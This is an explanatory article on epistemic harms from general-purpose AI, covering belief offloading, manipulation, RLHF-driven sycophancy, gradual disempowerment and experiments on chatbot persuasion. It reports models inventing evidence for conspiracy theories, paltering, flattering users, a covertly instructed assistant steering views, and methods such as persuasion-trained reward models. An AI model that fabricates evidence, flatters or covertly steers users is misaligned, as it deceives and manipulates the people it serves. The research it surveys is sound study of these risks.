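# Epistemic harms from general-purpose AI as a systemic risk

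## What epistemic harm is and how it differs from an acute hazard

Epistemic (knowledge-related) harm is damage to a person's or society's ability to form accurate beliefs, reason well and correct mistakes. Propaganda, rumour and bad schooling caused it long before computers existed. The newest worry is general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products, such as chatbots, search engines, writing aids and companion apps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

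Much of the research on AI's dangers deals with acute hazards. An acute hazard strikes in an identifiable event with visible damage, such as a cyberattack or the release of an engineered virus. Epistemic harm from AI is mostly diffuse, which means that it is small for each person, builds up slowly and shows only in aggregate. Someone who asks a chatbot about her pension and comes away slightly too confident has suffered almost nothing. The concern is about what happens when a hundred million people do the same, every week, for years. (The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", a legal category with its own definition. Whether diffuse harms to belief fall inside it is a separate question from whether they are real.)

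### How one person's beliefs go wrong

Very little of what people believe comes from their own observation. They learn their date of birth from their parents and the condition of their arteries from a doctor whose reasoning they could not check. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how knowledge depends on other people, has long studied testimony and trust in experts (*Technohybridism*, 2026). Nobody could get by without either, so relying on a chatbot is not in itself a harm.

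Belief formation is the process that takes a person from evidence, testimony and reasoning to a view, or to the decision to hold no view yet. Withholding judgment matters because it keeps people from acting on guesses. Experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say “I don't know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) suggest that AI advice makes people less willing to do this.

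The most obvious damage to this process is a false belief. A second kind is weaker reasoning, because a person who hands over enough of her thinking may get worse at it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) uses the term "epistemic agency" for the ability to reason and to form or revise beliefs. Its concerns include the loss of curiosity, meaning the ability to notice gaps in one's own knowledge. A third kind is lost independence. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people who hold a belief mainly because an AI system endorsed it, or who keep it because the system continues to affirm it. Much of this is benign, and whether it does harm depends largely on how much the person takes part in the reasoning. Someone who works through the reasons and comparisons a chatbot supplies is still forming her own view.

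A harm to reasoning can occur even when the resulting belief is true. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, and it correctly says no. In the first case, he reads the explanation, checks the leaflet and understands which ingredient causes the problem. In the second, he accepts the answer without checking, as he has done with several hundred earlier questions, and he no longer reads leaflets at all. In the third, the chatbot invents a story about a patient who died, and he obeys out of fear. He ends up with the same true belief each time, so a test that scored only the accuracy of that belief would not distinguish the three cases. But in the second case he will not notice when an answer is wrong, and in the third he has changed his mind for a reason unrelated to the medicines.

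### Persuasion, manipulation and process harm

The frightened man's case is an example of manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the source of the standard vocabulary for manipulation in AI research. It uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

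Philosophers' definitions of manipulation often require intent. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative AI outputs only by their likely effect on the reader, so their definition can apply to a chatbot even if it is unclear whether chatbots have intentions.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, and outcome harm is the damage that follows if the attempt succeeds. On many philosophical accounts, manipulation is wrong in itself because it fails to respect the person's autonomy, though other considerations can outweigh that wrong. Either harm can occur without the other. Manipulating a man into a safe choice about his medicines is a process harm with a good outcome. Rational persuasion can have a terrible outcome, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of someone persuaded to serve a child a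 nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

The distinction between manipulation and legitimate influence is clear in theory but hard to apply. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise while also shaming the client about his body, and most persuasive conversations are similarly mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. This disagreement matters because anyone who wants to count or forbid manipulative outputs has to decide which outputs qualify.

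### How a society's beliefs go wrong

A society forms beliefs too, in the loose sense that it comes to accept certain facts and acts on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the phrase "epistemic infrastructure" for the institutions and practices that establish facts, communicate decisions and resolve disagreements. These include courts, statistical offices, newspapers and scientific journals. This infrastructure depends on shared sources that people have reason to trust, a range of views wide enough to include the right one, and ways of finding and correcting errors.

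These conditions can fail even when everyone behaves sensibly. *Technohybridism* cites the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that many bad beliefs are rational responses to a degraded environment. If that is right, teaching critical thinking will not be enough, because a careful person surrounded by bad sources will still reach bad conclusions.

Diversity of views is the hardest of the conditions to appreciate. If 1,000 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong less than once in a billion times. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If all 1,000 instead adopt the answer of the same AI model, which is right 90% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the group is now wrong one time in ten, with no dissenter left to raise the alarm. Real people's errors are never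 fully independent, so the example exaggerates the loss, but it shows why a measurement of individual accuracy can miss a collective harm or even record it as an improvement.

The change in how people look things up makes the example less artificial. A search engine gives users a list of sources to compare, whereas a chatbot gives them one fluent synthesis. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) calls this a shift towards "epistemic centralization", though it grants that search protected pluralism only imperfectly.

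### The mechanisms

In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) sort the ways AI could cause such decline into three categories. Persuasion and manipulation covers deliberate uses, such as political propaganda or incitement to crime, and some unintended harms. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside aid, as people have long done with notebooks and calculators. Yang and colleagues argue that offloading to AI is qualitatively different and risks cognitive decline. Feedback loops arise when people and AI systems draw on each other's output. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) describes a loop in which an AI system influences people's beliefs, those beliefs enter the material on which developers retrain it, and distortions can accumulate with each cycle. Yang and colleagues expect the three mechanisms to amplify one another. This seems plausible because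 people who stop checking AI answers are easier to persuade, and when many people accept the same answer and repeat it in writing, later models can learn from it.

They class sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than give accurate answers, as an unintentional harm under persuasion. It deserves separate treatment because it can occur without anyone intending it. A platform can ban a propagandist, or a prosecutor can charge one, but a flattering chatbot may result from an ordinary attempt to please customers, and the cause lies in how developers train it.

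Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. To make it useful in conversation, they then show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, so that the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

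The score reflects what raters liked at the moment of rating. If they prefer the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers only 55% of the time, agreeableness adds about 0.2 points to the score, and training then pushes the chatbot towards it in every conversation. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a consistent tendency in the chatbot. Bengio and colleagues warn that such training may reward models for manipulating users.

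### Acute and diffuse harm compared

| | Acute hazard | Diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Hours or days, with a recognisable start | Months or years, with no clear start |
| Visibility | Damage to a particular victim, place or system | A shift in averages, such as survey answers or test scores |
| Attribution | Investigators can often trace the event to one cause | AI is one influence among many on each person |
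| Distribution | Heavy for those it hits | Slight for each of very many people |
| Reversibility | Some losses are permanent, but the event ends and repair can start | Easy to reverse early, hard once skills and institutions have decayed |
| Countable incident | Yes, with a date and a report | None |

These are tendencies, and not every epistemic harm is diffuse. In January 2024, AI-generated phone calls in the voice of President Biden reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them to "save their vote" for November (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, working draft, March 2026). The calls were an attack on what people believed, with a date, a victim and a culprit to look for. Air pollution, by contrast, is a diffuse harm that has little to do with belief. Epidemiologists can estimate how many deaths it causes in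 a city without being able to name anyone it killed.

A hypothetical case shows how a large epistemic harm could have the same character. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot, and that over a year it moves one user in 200, or 500,000 people, from a correct view to a mistaken one on whether some vaccine is safe. Suppose also that another 10 million users would have changed their view that year anyway, because of a news story or a conversation with a relative. The total rises from 10 million to 10.5 million, and nobody, including the users themselves, can tell which 500,000 changed their minds because of the chatbot. These users have nothing to complain about, so the company receives no reports, and each transcript might contain nothing worse than a slightly one-sided summary.

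Researchers can find an effect like this with a randomised experiment. They randomly assign people to use the chatbot or do something else, then compare the groups. Because assignment is random, other influences, such as cousins and news stories, affect both groups about equally, and a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the chatbot.

Researchers often express that difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers ordinarily vary. If people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 is a shift of 2.5 points and an effect of 0.4 is a shift of 10. If the answers also follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.4 moves her to about the 66th. On a question that splits the public evenly, those effects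 would move about 4% and 16% of people across the midpoint, respectively.

On the same assumptions, one changed mind in 200 corresponds to an effect of 0.0125. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, an experiment needs about 100 people in each group if the effect is 0.4, about 1,600 if it is 0.1, and about 100,000 if it is 0.0125. An effect that changes half a million minds can therefore be far too small for an ordinary study to detect.

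The 500,000 changed minds are not a harm by definition. If the chatbot had used good evidence to move the same number of people from a mistaken view to a correct one, the result would be welcome. *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists beneficial uses of AI, such as tracing where a claim comes from and collecting the best arguments on each side. It adds that most of the task may be getting people to want accuracy in the first place.

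### Weaker responses to other dangers

The main argument for counting diffuse epistemic harm among the serious risks of AI, even though each instance is mild, is that a society that reasons badly also handles its other problems badly. In a pandemic, for example, officials have to work out what is happening and then have people believe them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about military crises and economic shocks. It concludes that an assessment should look at the effect on coordination and response, because the quantity of synthetic content is a poor measure of harm.

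Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an example in which no message is false. Government agencies that invite public comment on a proposed rule have learned to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares and knows the subject. Once AI can write such letters for anyone, they are little evidence of either, and officials may misjudge public opinion even if every letter comes from a real citizen who agrees with its contents. Similarly, if convincing arguments for false claims become easy to produce, a convincing argument is weaker evidence than it used to be, even when it is sound. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that the institutions at risk include those that govern AI itself, which have to decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it.

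This reasoning is persuasive, but it has little empirical support so far. Bengio and colleagues call the possibility that individual losses of autonomy could add up to broad social effects "highly speculative", and note that researchers lack methods for detecting or measuring such effects. Without those methods, the fear remains unsupported, but the absence of alarming data is also only weak reassurance.

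In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious version of the argument, which they contrast with the familiar story of an AI system suddenly seizing control. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. It is also because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that profit from things that are bad for people can pursue them more efficiently. Trouble in one system also spreads to others, as when firms use economic power to shape policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could eventually lose the ability to command resources or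 influence outcomes, and that this loss could be permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs as part of culture. Beliefs have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. That limit doesn't apply to content that AI systems produce, select and pass on. Societies also had decades to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies" against spam and online radicalisation, and they may not have as long to adapt to AI. A small early example they give is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the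 actual harm was slight.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques such gradual scenarios and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. The argument also has a problem with evidence. Kulveit and colleagues say that people underrate the protection they get from being needed because nobody has ever seen a society without that protection. That may well be true, but it also means there is no example from which to learn how fast such a society would go wrong, or whether it would.

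The case for epistemic harm does not depend on the whole argument about gradual disempowerment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that the failures they describe do not require full automation of human work, only a change in how much effort it takes to write, check and take part. The two are connected mostly because people would have to notice gradual disempowerment, if it is a real danger, and agree on a response, and epistemic harm weakens both abilities.

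### How experts rank these harms

Because there are no society-wide measurements, some researchers have asked experts for their opinions. One method is the Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected by 2030 without extra precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

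False or misleading information ranked fifth, with a mean severity of 3.44 out of 5, just below the 3.49 shared by the top three risks, which included weapons and cyberattacks. The experts saw a larger difference in the chance of catastrophic harm, which they put at 12.8% for false information and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence and 21.6% chose the loss of consensus reality, which put both among the top five.

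Saeri and colleagues note that these figures record what the panel believes, and warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The results for overreliance on AI deserve particular caution. It ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest this may be because their severity scale does not capture everything the experts care about, and add that security harms may be easier to picture on it than gradual change. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, property, money, privacy and democratic norms, but not the ability to think for oneself.

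## Persuasion and manipulation in conversation

Persuasion is the easiest of these harms to measure because researchers can observe a whole attempt in a ten-minute experiment. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model that researchers have told to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group that chats about something harmless.

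Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, describe one such conversation. A participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour. The researchers had told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue that this was true. The model agreed with the participant's suspicion and supplied invented evidence. As it supplied more, the participant went from tentative worry to writing that people needed to stand up to those in power, and ended the conversation 99% confident.

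In a typical conversation, the person gives her reasons, often unprompted, and the model answers them with specific, factual-sounding claims. Her next message shows which claims convinced her, and the model can build on that. A leaflet can't do this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), some participants read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o and others discussed the same sort of issue with it. The conversation moved people 2.9 points further than the text did, which made it 41% more persuasive. With a newer model, GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%.

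People also seem to resist a chatbot's arguments less than a person's. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having one that was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it and also gave up defending their own view.

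### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* mainly examines which features of a model make it persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims using a model with web search, which they had validated against professional fact-checkers.

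Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computation used for training added about 1.6 points of persuasion, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Among commercial models, which companies train further by undisclosed methods, size had no reliable relation to persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is thought to be considerably larger, and 8.6 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently changed only the later stages of training between the two GPT-4o versions, and that made more difference than the predicted effect of a hundredfold increase in computation.

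Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tried training models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion, rather than how much a rater would like it. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The effect of a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, which was level with the August 2024 GPT-4o or slightly ahead. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no detectable gain.

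The laptop result implies that persuasion can't be fully controlled through the large companies, because safeguards on their commercial models have no effect on a small open model that someone has tuned for propaganda at home.

Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave them each participant's starting opinion and explanation of it, and in some versions also the participant's age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no more than 1 point in any version. The result was surprising because fears about AI propaganda have often centred on "microtargeting", the tailoring of messages to personal data. Perhaps such data adds little in a conversation because people state their objections anyway.

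Instructions had a larger effect. Each model received one of eight prompts, most of them based on a theory of persuasion. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some respected techniques did worse than that basic instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens.

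The successful methods all put more checkable claims into a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

The claims were fairly accurate overall, with 81% scoring above the midpoint on an accuracy scale. But the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A plausible explanation is that a model that must produce 25 factual claims about one narrow policy runs out of accurate ones.

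The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers explicitly told a large Llama model to make things up, and it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. So the inaccuracy looks like an unintended by-product of making many claims, though that doesn't make it less harmful. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that a system combining all the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

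### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A shift of 10 or 12 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled human could achieve in the same kind of text chat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to be persuaded. To find strong human persuaders, they held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and selected the naturally persuasive ones. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, they hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

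| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | None |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | Saw the issues a week ahead |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 3 hours of live practice |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | About 8 hours of paid research |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | About 16 hours of research, plus practice against the AI |
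| AI models | About 12.9 | An instruction to use information |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They learned to write longer messages with 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about a point, which could have been due to chance.

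A debater typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then made the AI wait about 92 seconds and keep to about 55 words, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. Its claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. Readers' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well they felt understood.

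This is better evidence for the importance of information than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers imposed the limit. The evidence is still imperfect, since the limit changed speed and length as well as the number of claims. But it suggests that the AI was about as skilled at rhetoric as a well-prepared world-class debater. The AI also typed much faster. In speech, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second, its lead might shrink or vanish, though none of these experiments tested that.

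It is not obvious whether such a conversation is manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Thirty-seven claims in six or seven replies only partly fit that description. Each claim is a reason of sorts, but nobody could inspect them at that rate, and the participants evidently didn't. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. A conversation in which a third of the claims are false would seem to meet El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, even if nobody told the model to lie.

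The effects of a single conversation also largely wore off within ten months. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

### Donations and petitions

People who report a new opinion in a survey may not act on it. In the last of the four experiments, which measured donations, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Afterwards they could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new donation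 decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and their academic partners also studied political action in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The two experiments involved 14,779 adults in the UK. A model tried to persuade each person in the treatment groups to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and pressed the button. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

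Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (a correlation of 0.05). The fact-heavy approach that works best for changing opinions was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the techniques added 23.7 points.

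Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest an explanation from political science, which distinguishes persuading opponents from mobilising supporters. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If so, a study that measures only opinions will miss a campaign that gets people to act without changing their beliefs. That may be a serious political effect, but it is doubtful whether it is an epistemic one, since a supporter of disarmament who signs a petition for it has not come to believe anything false.

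### True and false conclusions

If chatbots were much more persuasive when arguing for the truth, their widespread use might leave people better informed on balance. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested for this advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were undecided about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

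| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The first two rows show no average advantage for truth and no benefit from GPT-4o's safeguards. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of cases with or without them. Truth did have an advantage in producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favor of one.

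The third row shows the results when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues added a sentence or two to the prompt telling the model to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of arguing for conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, while the effect of arguing against them hardly changed. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. Often it started to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and participants in these conversations came away believing it less. Even when the model did argue for the theory as instructed, its effect was only 64% of GPT-4o's without the restriction.

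The remaining 4.6 points are a problem for any plan to police persuasion by fact-checking. Only 5.9% of the restricted model's claims in favor of the conspiracy theories were clearly false. It misled people mostly by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice called "paltering". A fact-checker who goes through such a conversation line by line may find nothing to correct.

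Developers can evidently build a similar restriction into the model. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories even when told to promote them, and belief among its participants fell by 14 points. Of its claims, 3.6% were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. The public could use all four models at the time, so the difference reflects what the companies had chosen to train for or had not thought to train for.

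Correction worked well. After the first experiment, the participants who had heard the case for their theory learned that the model had misled them, then talked to a second copy that rebutted the first copy's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The chemtrails participant's belief fell from 99% to 10%. This shows that the new beliefs were still easy to reverse within the hour. It is weaker evidence about ordinary life, where people rarely learn right after a conversation that they were misled and which claims were false.

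The conversations had different effects on what people would say in public and what they believed in private. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share of participants who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised that share by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and the increases could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they publicly endorse than about what they privately suspect. If this holds for real posts, it would slow the spread of AI-induced falsehoods from person to person.

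The right-hand column of the table is also good news. Friends and relatives find it hard to talk someone out of a false belief because they run out of patience or don't know enough about technical details, such as the melting point of steel. A chatbot has the patience and the knowledge to do it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which such dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to theories that are still developing. A policy that only made chatbots less persuasive would remove this benefit along with the danger.

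### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments skip the hardest step, which is getting someone to have the conversation. Outside the laboratory, most people don't spend fifteen minutes listening to a machine argue about housing policy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies have had superhuman persuaders, the results should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of such results. This is a reasonable challenge, but a diffuse effect could go unnoticed, so testing for one requires an experiment in ordinary conditions.

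Velez and colleagues published a randomized experiment in November 2026. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and a phone app, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group of 1,422 people had an assistant with a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 had the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also had the assistant without the instruction, but at the end they had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

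The secret instruction told the model to bring up basic income only in conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation. The model was to mention it in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation and not at all if no natural opening came up.

Few conversations offered an opening to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's version of the service. By the end, 60% of the group had seen a mention, but the subject came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

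Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the open conversation shifted 21% of people and the covert campaign shifted about 1%, too few to distinguish from no effect.

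The covert result has two parts, and it helps to separate them:

population effect = share exposed × effect on each exposed person

This holds if the people who never saw a mention didn't change, which is a safe assumption for most of them. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by the 60% of people who were exposed gives an effect of about 0.057 per exposed person. Velez and colleagues use a stricter measure, counting only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side and subtracting the number that would have happened anyway. By that measure, the instruction reached an extra 51% of people, and the effect on each of them was 0.068.

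Either figure suggests that covert persuasion was weak mainly because each exposure had little effect, although the natural reading of the experiment is that it seldom reached anyone. If low exposure had been the only obstacle, and each exposed person had moved as far as in the open conversation, the overall effect would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22. Limited reach therefore weakened the covert campaign by a factor of 1.7, while the weakness of each exposure reduced its effect by a factor of about six.

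Each covert exposure was weak because it was brief and the user was there for something else. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't make up for this. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no more.

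Timing may also explain some of the tenfold gap, which compares a fresh effect with a partly faded one. The survey measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while some of the covert mentions were weeks old. Among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on each exposed person was 0.14, though Velez and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal. They had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the 0.36 effect remained, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. If the effect of the open conversation faded as fast as those in the 2025 experiments, the ratio between the two methods after a month would be closer to four to one than ten to one, though this is a guess.

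In a separate test, one open conversation about basic income with the same two models shifted people's views by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, so the earlier result was not due to the models being unable to persuade.

Users of the covert version were slightly more likely to say that the service felt biased and seemed to be trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. They also point out that outsiders can catch this kind of persuasion, because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers. Their opening example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. People noticed immediately when, in May 2025, it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

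On a question that splits the public evenly, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would still move about 1.4% of people across the midpoint, or 1.4 million out of 100 million users. That is nearly three times the effect in the hypothetical vaccine case. Unlike that effect, this one was measured, but even with 2,566 people in the final comparison it was only just distinguishable from zero.

### How far the field experiment reaches

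The study by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence so far on how much a chatbot company could quietly shift public opinion, and it should lower most people's estimate. But it tests one method on one issue. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into everyday talk about money and work. A campaign about abortion, which came up in 0.04% of conversations on their service, would probably have done worse. The participants were also easier to reach than ordinary users, since the researchers paid them $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations.

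Other features of the study point the opposite way. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters invited enrolled, all of them in three American states, and they knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. They also had only four weeks with the model. The company in this scenario could only add a paragraph to the model's instructions, whereas a real one could train the model to persuade, as the 2025 experiments did, or steer it towards slanted sources. It could also tilt answers across hundreds of topics in the same political direction, without naming any policy often enough to attract attention. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad slant would give auditors more to find, but this holds only if auditors are checking the model.

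The experiment has little bearing on people who set out to persuade openly, for whom the relevant figure is 0.36. If a campaign texts a million voters and 1% stay for a full conversation, the average effect across the million is 0.0036, which is a tenth of the covert assistant's effect and too small to move public opinion. But a fraudster or an extremist recruiter needs only the few who reply, and AI lets him talk to all of them at once.

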